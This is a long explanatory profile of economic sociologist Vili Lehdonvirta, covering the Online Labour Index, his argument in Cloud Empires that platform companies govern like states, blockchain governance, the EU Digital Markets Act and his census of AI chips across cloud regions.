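# Vili Lehdonvirta on platform power, the geography of AI computing and national sovereignty

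## Who is Vili Lehdonvirta, and what led him from online work to AI infrastructure?

Vili Lehdonvirta, a Finnish economic sociologist, studies who owns and governs digital infrastructure. He is Professor of Technology Policy in the Department of Computer Science at Aalto University in Finland. He and colleagues at the University of Oxford built the Online Labour Index, which measures how much freelance work clients post on online labour platforms. He argued in his book *Cloud Empires* (2022) that the companies behind large digital platforms have come to govern much as states do. A digital platform is an online system, such as Amazon's marketplace or the freelancing site Upwork, where a company sets and enforces the rules under which others trade or work. His recent research maps the data centres and chips on which artificial intelligence (AI) runs, and the countries whose companies own them.

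Lehdonvirta's chair at the Oxford Internet Institute ended in July 2025, according to the list of posts on the institute's *Professor Vili Lehdonvirta* page, but many online biographies still give it as a second current post. The institute's own page is headed "Former Professor", yet the text below introduces him as a current Oxford professor. The biographies on the OECD's *Vili Lehdonvirta* page and the Oxford Department of Sociology's *Vili Lehdonvirta* page do the same, although both list Aalto first. He remains an associate member of the sociology department.

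### From game worlds to online work

Lehdonvirta was a software developer before he became an academic. He programmed games, according to Jesus College, Oxford, where he has been a Senior Research Fellow. He took a master's degree at the Helsinki University of Technology in 2005 and a doctorate in economic sociology at the University of Turku in 2009. His early research was about the economies inside online games, where players pay real money for swords, coins and characters that exist only on a publisher's servers. These goods cost almost nothing to copy, but they have a price because the designer makes them scarce. In *Virtual Economies*, Lehdonvirta and Castronova (2014) taught game designers how to build and analyse such economies using markets, institutions and money. Chambers-Jones (2014), in *Book Review*, read the book more broadly, as a starting point for rethinking problems in real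 economies.

The game worlds also contained jobs. In *Knowledge Map of the Virtual Economy*, a report for a World Bank development programme, Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist (2011) estimated that 100,000 people in countries such as China and Vietnam earned their main income by gathering virtual goods or playing on behalf of wealthier customers. They put the trade's gross revenue at about $3 billion in 2009. In their example, a player in the United States pays $100 for currency in the game World of Warcraft. The payment company keeps $2, a large Chinese retailer keeps $30, a small gaming studio keeps $45 after wages, and the worker who gathered the gold gets $23.

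The same report also covered microwork, a newer industry in which companies split information work into tasks of 2 to 30 seconds and send them to workers over the internet. A typical task was to judge whether two images showed the same product. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist thought the market was worth at most tens of millions of dollars in 2010 and might reach billions a year within five years, but they expected wage competition to limit what workers could earn. Lehdonvirta continued to study online work at Oxford, where he arrived in 2013. The Oxford Internet Institute's post *Geographies of gold farming* presented new research on game labour as part of a broader project on online work. From 2015 to 2021 he led iLabour, a large study of how platforms affect labour markets and development.

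### How the Online Labour Index works

Official statistics measure online freelancing poorly. A labour force survey counts a person with a day job as employed, so a second job done online in the evening does not change the figures. Clients and workers are also often in different countries, so no single statistical office can survey both. In *Online Labour Index* (2018), Kässi and Lehdonvirta proposed a substitute for the conventional statistic of new job vacancies.

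The researchers began with a list of 40 prominent platforms on which hiring, payment and delivery all happen online, which excludes services such as Uber. They ranked these by estimated visitors and took the top five from which they could collect data: Upwork, Freelancer, Amazon Mechanical Turk, PeoplePerHour and Guru. Together the five drew at least 70% of the traffic. Software periodically saved each site's list of open vacancies, and the researchers counted a vacancy as new the first time it appeared. They sorted the vacancies into six occupational classes adapted from Upwork's own categories. For the 15% without a usable category, they trained a classifier on 1,172 postings they had labelled by hand.

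Only Upwork and Guru showed the client's country, so Kässi and Lehdonvirta assumed that within each occupation the other three platforms had the same mix of client countries, an assumption they admitted "might be questionable". They set the level of May 2016 at 100 and expressed every later figure relative to it. They published no absolute totals because the method misses the smaller platforms and any job that a client posts and fills between two visits. The index still shows the direction and size of change as long as the missing share stays constant.

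Stephany, Kässi and colleagues (2021), in *Online Labour Index 2020*, describe the enlarged version, which Lehdonvirta's group made with the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. It added three Spanish-language and three Russian-language platforms. To keep the new sites from producing an artificial jump, the group used chain linking, a standard method for joining an old series to a new one at the point of overlap. It also estimated the share of women from the first names and countries on 14,838 profiles: 39% overall, 41% in the United States and 28% in India. (The documentation is not quite consistent. The 2021 paper names Fiverr among the original five platforms, where the 2018 paper has Guru.)

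In May 2021, Lehdonvirta announced a joint data site with the ILO in *Introducing the Online Labour Observatory* (2021). When iLabour ended that year, his team transferred the system to the ILO. The system is no longer running, and data collection stopped in September 2024 because of limits on access to the data, according to the Online Labour Observatory's *Decoding the Online Labour Index (2016–2024)*.

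### What the group found

By January 2018 the index was about 21% above its starting level. Most of the rise came in a single surge in spring 2017, which Kässi and Lehdonvirta traced to the platforms' marketing. By early 2021 the index was roughly 90% above its mid-2016 level. Software and technology was the largest category throughout, with about a third of vacancies in the first paper and 43% in 2021. In the first paper, creative work came second and clerical work third, while professional services such as law and accounting made up only 2%. Clients in the United States posted about half of all vacancies, and the top five countries, which also included the United Kingdom, India, Australia and Canada, accounted for over 90%. Clients everywhere wanted much the same mix of skills even though their national economies differ greatly, so Kässi and Lehdonvirta inferred that the information technology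 industry did most of the hiring in each country.

The demand figures are reasonably reliable, especially from 2021, but the figures on where workers live need more caution. Stephany and colleagues reported that India's share of the online workforce rose from 25% in 2017 to 33% in 2021, and Bangladesh's from 10% to 15%. The Online Labour Observatory has since downgraded all the worker data to a "proof of concept" and warned that trends in it probably reflect inconsistent collection. India's share may have risen, but the index is poor evidence that it did.

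An index of postings also doesn't show how many people work online. Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021) estimated that number in *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?* They listed 351 platforms and found published numbers of registered workers for 162 of them, 140 million in all. For the rest, they trained a model to predict the number from web traffic and search popularity, which added 23 million. The total of 163 million counts profiles, most of them idle. About 19 million had ever obtained work, and about 5 million had completed ten projects or earned $1,000. These two estimates are based on data from only the six or seven platforms that disclosed such information.

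Surveyed freelancers were also active on 1.83 platforms on average, and adjusting for this reduces the two figures to about 10 million and 2.7 million people. The last adjustment, for accounts that several people share, seems to contain an error. Kässi and colleagues say they multiply by 1.21, which would give about 12.6 million and 3.3 million, but the paper's figures of 8.5 million and 2.3 million come from dividing. Either way, the people with a substantial amount of online work numbered in the low millions.

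### How far does this describe the labour behind AI?

AI developers depend on data labelling, in which people tag images, transcribe speech or grade a model's answers so that a system can learn from the results. This work is often split into microtasks, but many microtasks have nothing to do with AI. Most of what clients buy on Upwork is other work, such as building a website, designing a logo or translating a text.

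The index covers data labelling only marginally. It includes labelling jobs posted on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for very small tasks, but Kässi and Lehdonvirta put them under "clerical and data entry", together with customer service, transcription and virtual assistants. Because labelling has no separate series, a fall in clerical postings does not show whether labelling fell. The index also omits people who label data as employees of an outsourcing firm, since Kässi and colleagues treat business process outsourcing as a separate kind of work. This is a large gap, and Lehdonvirta's 2011 report with Ernkvist had already listed outsourcing firms among the sources of microworkers.

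The index and its data have been more useful for studying how generative AI has affected demand for freelancers. The Online Labour Observatory's *Has ChatGPT affected online labour demand?* compared average demand before and after the chatbot became widely available. Demand for writing and translation fell by about 10%, software showed no clear change, and creative work and sales support rose by around 5%. This comparison cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from those of other changes at the time, and the Observatory notes that the decline in administrative jobs had begun earlier.

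Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, got closer to a causal answer. They sorted postings from one large platform into 116 groups of skills, used a language model to classify each group as replaceable by AI, complementary to it or unaffected, and compared how demand for them changed after ChatGPT's launch. The postings came through the Online Labour Index project and cover 2021 to 2023, according to the summary by Empirical Economics of AI, which reports that demand for replaceable skills fell 24% relative to unaffected ones. The fall was largest for short jobs. Demand for machine-learning skills grew by 24% and demand for chatbot development nearly tripled, according to the Complexity Science Hub's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*, but novices lost ground even in fields that AI complements. Lehdonvirta's long-standing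 collaborator Otto Kässi is an author of the study, though Lehdonvirta himself is not.

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) summarises another recent platform study, by Demirci and colleagues, who are outside Lehdonvirta's group. The study found that postings for automation-prone writing and coding work fell 21% relative to manual-intensive work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Image-creation postings fell 17% after image generators arrived.

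The newest figures come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026). Chin and colleagues work at OpenAI and Upwork, which gives them unusually good data but also a commercial interest in the subject. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, content writing's share of Upwork postings fell by 0.57 percentage points to 1.27%. Web development's share fell by nearly 2 points while mobile development's rose by 2.27, a difference that a broad "software" category hides. A category can gain share even in a shrinking market, and Chin and colleagues mention in passing that content-writing postings fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall between 2023 and 2025, so the total was falling too. AI-related postings had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than other postings of the same type and month.

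Interviews add freelancers' own accounts to the evidence from postings. Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi and interviewed 20, who described sharper competition and a constant need to adapt. The 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* were working with the same tools that their clients could use instead of hiring them. Both samples are small and consist of ordinary freelancers rather than data labellers. None of this evidence settles whether demand for data labellers rose or fell over these years.

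### From platforms to data centres

When Lehdonvirta joined Aalto, while still working half-time at Oxford, he described his change of subject in the HIIT interview *The digital world isn't a separate dimension in some virtual cloud*. He had long studied how digital markets and platforms became concentrated in the hands of a few technology giants, and the power this gave them over smaller companies. By then, many more people were debating how to regulate those giants. His new question was how politics and business together decide where computing happens. The two subjects are related, because a freelancer on Upwork works on terms that the platform's owner sets, and a ministry that runs its services in Amazon's data centres is in a somewhat similar position.

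The European Research Council awarded the new programme, GEOCLOUD, a five-year grant of €2.5 million, which Aalto holds. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Vili Lehdonvirta amongst four outstanding Oxford research leaders awarded major grant* (2024) announced the grant in April. According to its description at CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the project will measure, country by country, how exposed public-sector and financial services are to cloud providers. It will also test whether government policies affect who owns the data centres and where they are located. It focuses on Northern Europe and on East and Southeast Asia, where American and Chinese companies compete.

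GEOCLOUD is the main project of the Digital Economic Security Lab, a joint Aalto and Oxford group that Lehdonvirta founded in 2024 with money from the European Research Council and the Dieter Schwarz Foundation. The lab's premise, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL)* page, is that "computational power translates to political power". The lab also charts the computing clusters behind AI services. Kässi has also moved to Aalto, and in March 2026 he, Lehdonvirta and two colleagues published the first version of the lab's data repository.

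### The vocabulary of cloud and AI computing

The public cloud is computing that any customer can rent on demand, usually from a private company. Here "public" means open to all customers, not state-owned. The few very large companies that sell it, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, are called hyperscalers. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The political geography of AI infrastructure* estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure. Hyperscalers offer their capacity in cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres under one place name. Each region contains availability zones of roughly one to three large data centres.

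AI compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. The most important chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many calculations at once. Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100 are successive generations of GPU. Training builds an AI model from data, which for a large model takes large numbers of recent GPUs working together. Inference runs the finished model each time a user makes a request, and GPUs that have become too slow for training can often still do this.

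## Why does he say that platforms govern like states, and what remedy does he offer?

Before he mapped data centres, Lehdonvirta tried to explain why the internet economy ended up with such powerful rulers. Many of its founders had wanted to free people from governments and middlemen. In *The Great Betrayal* (2023), an essay for the Blog of the American Philosophical Association with excerpts from *Cloud Empires*, he argues that eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar was sincere, as was John Perry Barlow, a writer who hoped for an online society without state authority. Their plans failed because faster communication doesn't solve some problems of trade between strangers, such as whether a buyer can trust that the goods will arrive or a worker can trust that the client will pay.

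### How online markets acquired rulers

Usenet, a network of discussion groups from the 1980s, had a marketplace with nobody in charge. In Rational Reminder's interview *Understanding Crypto 15*, Lehdonvirta explains that traders kept their promises because the community shunned cheats, as a village would. In the 1990s, commercial internet providers brought in millions of newcomers who did not know one another. Scammers and spammers took over, and the marketplace collapsed.

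eBay began in the mid-1990s with a more formal kind of reputation, in which buyers and sellers rated each other. Ratings did not stop the fraud either, so the company added detailed rules resembling a legal code, as Rintamäki recounts in *Alustayhtiöitä kesyttämässä* (2024), a Finnish review of the book. Even Ross Ulbricht, the libertarian founder of the drug market Silk Road, found that he could not run a large market without coercion. Lehdonvirta concludes that informal trust works only up to a certain size, and that whoever supplies order beyond it becomes an authority. Two other forces then enlarge the authority's reach. A company gains efficiency by bringing monitoring, payment and dispute settlement under one roof, and the data it collects there allow it to plan the market centrally. Uber, for example, forecasts demand and partly steers its drivers.

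This history can make the outcome look more inevitable than it was. Niamh Healy, in her review *Cloud empires*, points out that the US government deliberately kept public utility regulation away from internet services in the 1990s, a choice the book discusses only briefly. Ergen (2024), in *Whose social order?*, also warns that an author who explains companies by the problems they solve may come to assume that the companies solve them well. Lehdonvirta replied in the same *Socio-Economic Review* symposium that the problems limit which institutions can work, while struggles between groups decide who gains from those institutions. This answers Ergen better than it answers Healy, since earlier regulation might have produced different companies.

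### What Upwork took over from the state

Upwork is the clearest example of what Lehdonvirta means by governing. More than 90% of its contracts are between people in different countries, according to his group's research. He told Grohmann, in *Platform Economy in an Institutional Approach*, about a Filipino freelancer whose client in London refused to pay. Suing in London would have cost far more than the job was worth, if it was possible at all. The freelancer could instead complain to the platform, whose staff would judge the case under its own rules. The company had taken over contract enforcement, which is normally the work of courts.

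At the start of *Cloud Empires*, Lehdonvirta follows one such judge, Zara Khan, a dispute agent for a large marketplace. She had no real legal training and had to close up to forty cases a week to get her full bonus. The marketplace held the buyer's money in escrow, so neither side could touch it until the deal was complete. If the accused party did not answer within thirty days, the other side won automatically. Otherwise Khan first tried to mediate. In a dispute between an American client and a Bangladeshi supplier, mediation failed. She could have banned the supplier for good if she had found fraud, and either side could have appealed to a legally trained arbitrator, with the two parties and the company each paying a third of the cost. The sum was small, so Khan avoided a ban or an appeal by refunding the client and paying the supplier too, at the company's expense.

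Upwork also gives freelancers a kind of identity document, a profile that shows their past jobs and clients' ratings. Lehdonvirta's group found that this record is especially valuable to workers from poorer countries. Clients initially pay these workers less for the same work because they assume they are less skilled. As the workers accumulate good ratings, their pay rises faster than that of workers from rich countries, though the gap never fully closes.

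Upwork's fees resemble taxes, and it can change them without asking anyone. It used to take a flat 10% of earnings. It then introduced a scale on which freelancers with large, long contracts paid 5% and those doing short jobs paid 20%. Lehdonvirta calls this a regressive tax increase. Amazon raises much larger sums. He puts its 2020 income from seller fees at nearly $75 billion, or roughly 15% of the marketplace's sales of about $490 billion.

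Lehdonvirta also compares how many disputes platforms and courts handle. eBay says that it resolved over 60 million disputes in one year, while courts handled about 4 million cases in the United Kingdom, 11 million in China and 90 million, mostly traffic offences, in the United States. He infers that platform companies together probably settle more disputes than all the world's public courts. The comparison shows how often people depend on platforms to settle disputes, but a complaint about a missing parcel is a much smaller matter than most lawsuits.

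### How far does the comparison with states hold?

Lehdonvirta names territory as the main difference between platforms and states. A state's rules apply to everyone within its borders, while a platform's rules apply to everyone who has signed up, wherever they live. He calls platforms "states without estates". He sees this as a source of their power, because a company can offer traders in Lagos and Helsinki one set of rules, which no single state can do.

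Platforms' lack of armed force is a bigger problem for the analogy. James Muldoon, a political scientist who reviewed the book for the LSE Review of Books, calls the state's monopoly on violence a "hard limit" to it. He adds that the book describes states mostly by their economic functions, which makes the resemblance look closer. Upwork can expel a freelancer and withhold disputed money, a severe punishment for someone whose whole income comes from the site. But it cannot imprison anyone, and it depends on states to protect its property. A government can order Upwork to change its rules, and Upwork can only lobby, sue or leave.

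Singal, another contributor to the symposium, asked why ordinary companies are not states too, since they have also long had complaint departments and internal tribunals. Lehdonvirta gave two answers. An ordinary company uses rules to direct its staff towards its own goals, whereas a marketplace lets the public make whatever deals they like, as a liberal state does. And an employee can move to another employer, but an app developer who dislikes Apple's rules has nowhere comparable to go. The second answer is more important to the argument, because if leaving were easy, a bad rule on Upwork would be little different from bad service in a shop.

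### Why can't users simply leave?

Economists usually explain the dominance of large platforms by network effects, meaning that each user gains when others join. Lehdonvirta explains more specifically that two people who sign a contract have to agree on which rules govern it, so they have to be on the same platform. A seller who moves alone leaves behind her customers, her ratings and her knowledge of how the site works. Every seller might prefer a rival's rules and still stay, because moving helps only if the others move too. Competition relies on individuals choosing separately, and Lehdonvirta argues that a community in this position needs a way to decide together.

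He is therefore sceptical of antitrust law. Splitting a marketplace into several smaller ones would reduce its owner's power, but each would be less useful to the people trading there. Barring Amazon from selling on its own marketplace would stop it from copying successful merchants' products, but not from charging excessive fees.

Arslan questions this in the same symposium. She points out that competing companies in some industries agree on common standards through joint bodies, and says antitrust action could push platform companies to do the same. She also suggests that rulers who face rivals have more reason to listen to their subjects. Lehdonvirta replied that Usenet already worked on shared standards, and that it collapsed because each provider left the policing of fraud and spam to the others. He said companies that maintain standards successfully usually rely on a state to enforce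 their agreements, and no such authority exists across borders. Usenet does show that common standards need an enforcer, but the failure of one marketplace in the 1990s isn't enough to conclude that a regulator would fail in that role today.

Rintamäki points to a more modest measure, which would let users take their profiles to a competitor. If an Upwork freelancer's ratings counted elsewhere, she would lose much less by leaving on her own.

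### Does Bitcoin remove the ruler?

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose creator, known only by the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto, wanted to make rulers of this kind unnecessary. Users of ordinary money have to trust a central bank not to devalue it and companies such as PayPal not to freeze their accounts. Nakamoto replaced these institutions with a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that thousands of computers hold and check. About every ten minutes, a kind of lottery decides which computer adds the next block of transactions. The computers' operators, called miners, can improve their odds by using more computing power.

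Lehdonvirta compares Bitcoin's lottery with the kleroterion, a slotted stone slab that ancient Athenians used to assign public offices by lot. Citizens put tokens into the slots, and randomly released black and white balls decided who would serve that day. Nobody held power long enough to abuse it. But the Athenians also had assemblies that made the laws these officials applied, and Nakamoto built nothing equivalent. Lehdonvirta's central argument in *The blockchain paradox* (2016) is that the network enforces Bitcoin's rules impartially, but people still write them.

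The gap became obvious in the block size dispute of about 2015 to 2017. Nakamoto had limited each block to one megabyte early on, apparently as a stopgap against spam. The limit allowed only three to seven transactions per second, compared with a peak of 56,000 on the Visa card network. As Bitcoin grew, some users waited hours for a payment to go through. One camp wanted larger blocks and another opposed them, but they had no procedure that both accepted as binding. The fight took place on social media and in private negotiations between developers, miners and businesses. The limit stayed largely in place, and some supporters of larger blocks left to start a separate currency, Bitcoin Cash.

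In *Mine the Gap*, Vidan and Lehdonvirta (2018) studied three earlier breakdowns, from 2013 to 2015. Each time, a few well-placed people managed the crisis through improvised negotiation, so users were trusting them whether they knew it or not. Supporters dismissed these episodes as temporary bugs or told critics that they did not understand the technology. Lehdonvirta later called the result "cryptocracy", or hidden rule. His "governance paradox" is that if a community finds an accountable way to make its rules, it already trusts some institution, and that institution could run the system on ordinary servers.

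Defenders of blockchains reply that dissatisfied users can fork the system, which means copying the software and the record and carrying on under different rules. This happened at Ethereum, a blockchain that runs automatic contracts, after someone exploited a flaw in an investment fund called the DAO in 2016 and withdrew about a third of its roughly $150 million. Under the fund's own terms, the code was the final authority, so the attacker claimed to have followed the rules. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin and others changed the record to return the money. Those who objected kept the old version going as Ethereum Classic.

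A fork lets these dissenters leave with their balances, an option that an unhappy Upwork freelancer lacks. Lehdonvirta replies that a currency is useful only if other people accept it, so a fork also requires coordination. If the ledger also records who owns a company's shares, a fork produces two conflicting lists of owners, and people have to decide which one counts. Someone also has to decide which version keeps the name. Large exchanges decided which version would trade as Bitcoin after its split, and a foundation owned the Ethereum trademark.

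Other defenders accept that Bitcoin has politics but want as little of it as possible. In *Some reflections on the Bitcoin block size war*, Buterin describes their view that a currency free from central control should change its rules rarely, and only when users overwhelmingly agree. *Constitutions and Blockchains* similarly treats a blockchain as a constitution, which is valuable partly because it is hard to amend. Lehdonvirta grants that this has some merit, but he objects that circumstances will eventually force a change. Quantum computers, for instance, might require new cryptography, and each way of introducing it would favour some users over others.

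Ordinary users also had some influence. During the block size dispute, a group of them threatened to adopt a change that the miners were blocking, and the threat alone helped settle the dispute. Lehdonvirta notes that the organisers had large social media followings, which most users lack. His narrower claim, that code does not abolish politics, has held up well. Ferreira (2025), in *The Myths of Blockchain Governance*, examined Bitcoin, Ethereum and other major blockchains and likewise found that power had moved to developers, foundations and companies. The paradox is less convincing, because people who trust a group to write the rules may still want protection against whoever runs the servers.

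### Who could make platform companies accountable?

Lehdonvirta doubts that state regulation can be enough, though he does not oppose it. Any one government represents only some of a platform's users. Many governments that want control over the companies are not democratic, and many democracies are too small to make the companies comply. The European Union is both democratic and powerful, but he is uneasy about Europeans once again writing rules for traders in Africa and Asia. Nationalisation would also leave many users unrepresented, because most large platform companies have their headquarters in the United States and European users would come under the control of the American government.

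He proposes that platform companies should answer to their users through political institutions in which users help make the rules. His precedent is the medieval market town, where merchants and craftsmen won self-government from feudal lords. The modern counterparts of these townspeople are app developers, successful online merchants and well-paid freelancers. He wants the law to help users organise and to protect them from retaliation when they do. He also often cites Virginia, which began in 1606 as an investor-owned company governed from London, and whose settlers gradually gained a say in governing it.

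His least successful case comes from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's microtask marketplace. Kristy Milland supported her family in Toronto by doing microtasks there after her husband lost his job, and worked so hard that she developed a repetitive strain injury. She ran Turker Nation, an important online forum for the workers, and later used it to organise a campaign asking Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to give them a say in the rules. Bezos had taken a personal interest in Mechanical Turk from its early days, according to The Nation's *How Crowdworkers Became the Ghosts in the Digital Machine*.

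The campaign gave scattered workers a public voice. Panteli and colleagues (2019), in *If he just knew who we were*, analysed forum posts and letters to Bezos from a Mechanical Turk campaign and found that workers can form real bonds of commitment even in precarious work. But few workers joined Milland's effort, and they did not win a say in the rules. Unlike factory workers, who once lived side by side and could stop strikebreakers at the gate, Mechanical Turk workers might be neighbours without knowing it and cannot see who is breaking a strike. Many also feared losing their accounts and had no time to spare. Milland began campaigning only after her husband found a job and she could stop doing the tasks.

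Irani's *Turkopticon* covers another organising effort among Mechanical Turk workers from 2009 to 2024, in which a software project grew into a workers' organisation.

Upwork's freelancers had more resources, and several thousand of them protested the new fee scale. Most came from richer countries, and some said the change did not affect them personally but they were angry on behalf of those it hurt. Upwork kept the new fees. Andrew Gazdecki did better when Apple changed its App Store rules in a way that would have destroyed his app business. He and other developers gathered thousands of supporters, called journalists and hired a lobbyist in Washington, and Apple backed down. Lehdonvirta concludes from these campaigns that collective action needs solidarity and outrage, but also participants with enough money and security to take the risk.

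Lehdonvirta chose these few cases, so they illustrate his theory more than they test it. Gazdecki's success depended partly on lawmakers, who might have acted if Apple had not. User organisation may therefore work best where companies already fear government action.

Muldoon doubts that prosperous users would fight for poorer ones. He writes that medieval burghers mostly defended their own interests once they had some power, and that the working class later fought hardest for democracy. Lehdonvirta tells the history in much the same way, and expects that workers would have to extend the burghers' rights to everyone. Rintamäki asks what happens on a platform like Mechanical Turk, which has no burghers. The book's theory has no good answer. Antonucci suggests in the symposium that platform unions could run mutual funds to cover gaps between jobs, as German workers did before Bismarck's welfare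 state. Arslan points out that Uber drivers who jointly demanded a minimum fare could face an antitrust case, a legal obstacle that governments could remove.

### What has the Digital Markets Act changed?

The EU's Digital Markets Act is the best available test of Lehdonvirta's doubts about regulation. It came into force in November 2022, weeks after the book appeared, and sets rules in advance for the largest platform companies, known as gatekeepers. The seven gatekeepers are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The first of them had to start complying in March 2024.

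Several of the results affect users' ability to leave. In its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the European Commission reports that more than 40 companies use new tools for moving personal data between services. Alternative app stores have opened, and users of other messaging services can now exchange messages with people on WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. The Commission is assessing its own law, but the companies had not made these changes before. The changes also weaken Lehdonvirta's argument from Usenet, because this time an authority is enforcing the shared standards. The Commission thought it too early to extend the messaging rule to social networks, where it found greater technical difficulties and limited demand.

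Enforcement has been slower. By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven cases for non-compliance. Two had ended in fines, for Apple and Meta, one had closed after Apple made changes, and four were still open. In July it fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and restricting developers on its app store, as Stanciuc reports in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* (2026). The law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's revenue, and this one was 0.25%, according to Trunzik's *EU-Rekordstrafen* (2026). *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, blames lax enforcement and political interference for the gatekeepers' continued dominance. The Commission's own *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) also describes the internet as "dominated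 by the few".

Lehdonvirta was too pessimistic if he meant that regulators could not force the companies to make it easier for users to leave. His point about representation has held up better. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, business users can question the gatekeepers at annual public workshops, a small step towards the hearing he wants for them, but they have no vote on the rules. The Act does not cover eBay, Upwork or Mechanical Turk, and it gives no rights to a developer in Lagos who sells to customers in Nairobi.

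## Where is the world's AI computing power, and what does its location let a government do?

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centres it depends on. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs in a data centre that uses megawatts of electricity, so inspectors can find the building and count the chips. By contrast, a government may have little power over a foreign platform company, because its software, staff and headquarters are all abroad.

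In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) describe how governments can use computing power to see who is developing AI, direct resources towards beneficial projects, and enforce restrictions on irresponsible ones. They warn that badly designed measures could harm privacy and centralise power. The supply of chips is unusually concentrated. A handful of firms, often just one, dominate several steps in making them, according to an article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. The United States has used that concentration to restrict exports to China.

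Lehdonvirta was interested in a later step, where companies install the chips and rent them out. A state's laws apply most firmly on its own territory, so a country with no AI companies and a small market might still set conditions on a data centre within its borders. It could, for example, require the operator to check a developer's model and data before training starts. How many countries could do this depends on where the chips are, and in 2023 nobody had mapped those in the public cloud.

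### The census of October 2023

Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins made the first such map in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). They checked the websites and customer menus of six hyperscalers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Customers have to choose a cloud region and can see which chips it offers, so the companies disclose this information themselves. For each region, the researchers recorded whether it offered any of five Nvidia chips: the V100 (2017), the A100 (2020), the H100 (2023), and the A800 and H800, which Nvidia designed for China to stay within US export limits. They also interviewed ten experts: five researchers, three people from hyperscalers and two from policy.

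The six companies had 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, and 101 of these regions, in 30 countries, offered GPUs. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States had 22, together almost half of the total. The H100 was available in only nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. None of the companies offered the A800 or H800.

The best chip on offer decides a country's group. One region with an A100 or H100 is enough for the Compute North, whose chips suit training. A country with nothing better than a V100 belongs to the Compute South, where the chips suit inference. All others are in the Compute Desert. The counts for five countries show how this works (a region can offer several types of chip):

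| Country | Group | Cloud regions | With GPUs | With H100 | With A100 | With V100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | North | 27 | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| China | North | 36 | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| Netherlands | North | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Brazil | South | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Finland | Desert | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Besides the United States and China, 15 countries were in the North and 13 in the South. These names fit the usual division between rich and poor countries fairly well, except for India in the North and Switzerland in the South. Most of the world was in the Desert, including nine countries that, like Finland, had a cloud region but none of the chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also place all lower-middle-income and poorer countries in the Desert, but this cannot be quite right, because India was in the North and the World Bank then classed it as lower-middle-income.

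They think a Northern country could influence AI development worldwide by requiring audits of models and data before training. A Southern country could decide which systems run on its own territory but would have less influence over how developers build them. A Desert country would depend on systems that others train and run under foreign law. Rich Desert countries could compensate with diplomacy or by paying for their own computers, but poor ones have few such options.

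### Why the best chips were in the United States

US export controls explain why China had no H100s, but not why Brazil or Switzerland had only V100s. One possible reason is that new chips reach other countries later than the US, because Nvidia is an American company with its strongest distribution at home.

Economies of scale also concentrate AI computing power in a few places. One interviewee said that very few cloud customers do groundbreaking AI development, so a provider does better with a few very large sites than with capacity spread everywhere. The first cluster of firms training large models was in the United States, and the hyperscalers put their most powerful equipment there. When demand grew elsewhere, developers could usually send their training to American cloud regions with no significant loss of performance, so the United States kept its early lead.

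Distance matters more for inference, which means running finished models, because it causes delay. A voice assistant that answers from another continent feels slow, and moving large amounts of data can be expensive. Companies therefore have a reason to run inference near their users, and the older V100 was good enough for that. This would explain why V100s were spread more evenly than newer chips. Politics may also matter. Japan, the United Kingdom and France each had as many A100 regions as V100 regions, and interviewees thought some European organisations needed to train on data that could not leave Europe.

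If AI computing is concentrated mainly because of slow diffusion, the gap should narrow as chips spread. If economies of scale are the main cause, the concentration could last for decades, as it has in other industries.

### What a count of regions misses

The census counted regions where a customer could rent a chip, so a region with fifty A100s counted the same as one with fifty thousand. Hyperscalers keep the quantities secret, and none of the interviewees could or would give figures. Most agreed that American regions probably had more of any given chip, so Lehdonvirta and colleagues argued that better data would make the American lead look larger. Later estimates of computing power support this argument. They also show how misleading the region count can be by itself, because it puts China ahead of the United States.

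The count also leaves out much of the world's AI hardware. The researchers excluded Google's TPU AI chips for practical reasons. Nvidia supplies a little over 60% of global AI compute and Google and Amazon much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The count also omits private clusters, such as the one for which Meta said it was buying about 340,000 Nvidia chips, and specialist GPU clouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius. TeleGeography's *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race* lists 18 major specialist clouds and reports that Microsoft and Google are among their biggest customers. The researchers placed Finland in the Desert even though the European supercomputer LUMI, with nearly 12,000 GPUs, is in the Finnish town of Kajaani.

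The line between South and North is also less sharp than the names suggest. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has since adopted the method, and its *AI compute* classes the V100 as suitable for fine-tuning, or adapting an existing model with further training. By that standard, Brazil could have set conditions on this kind of AI development.

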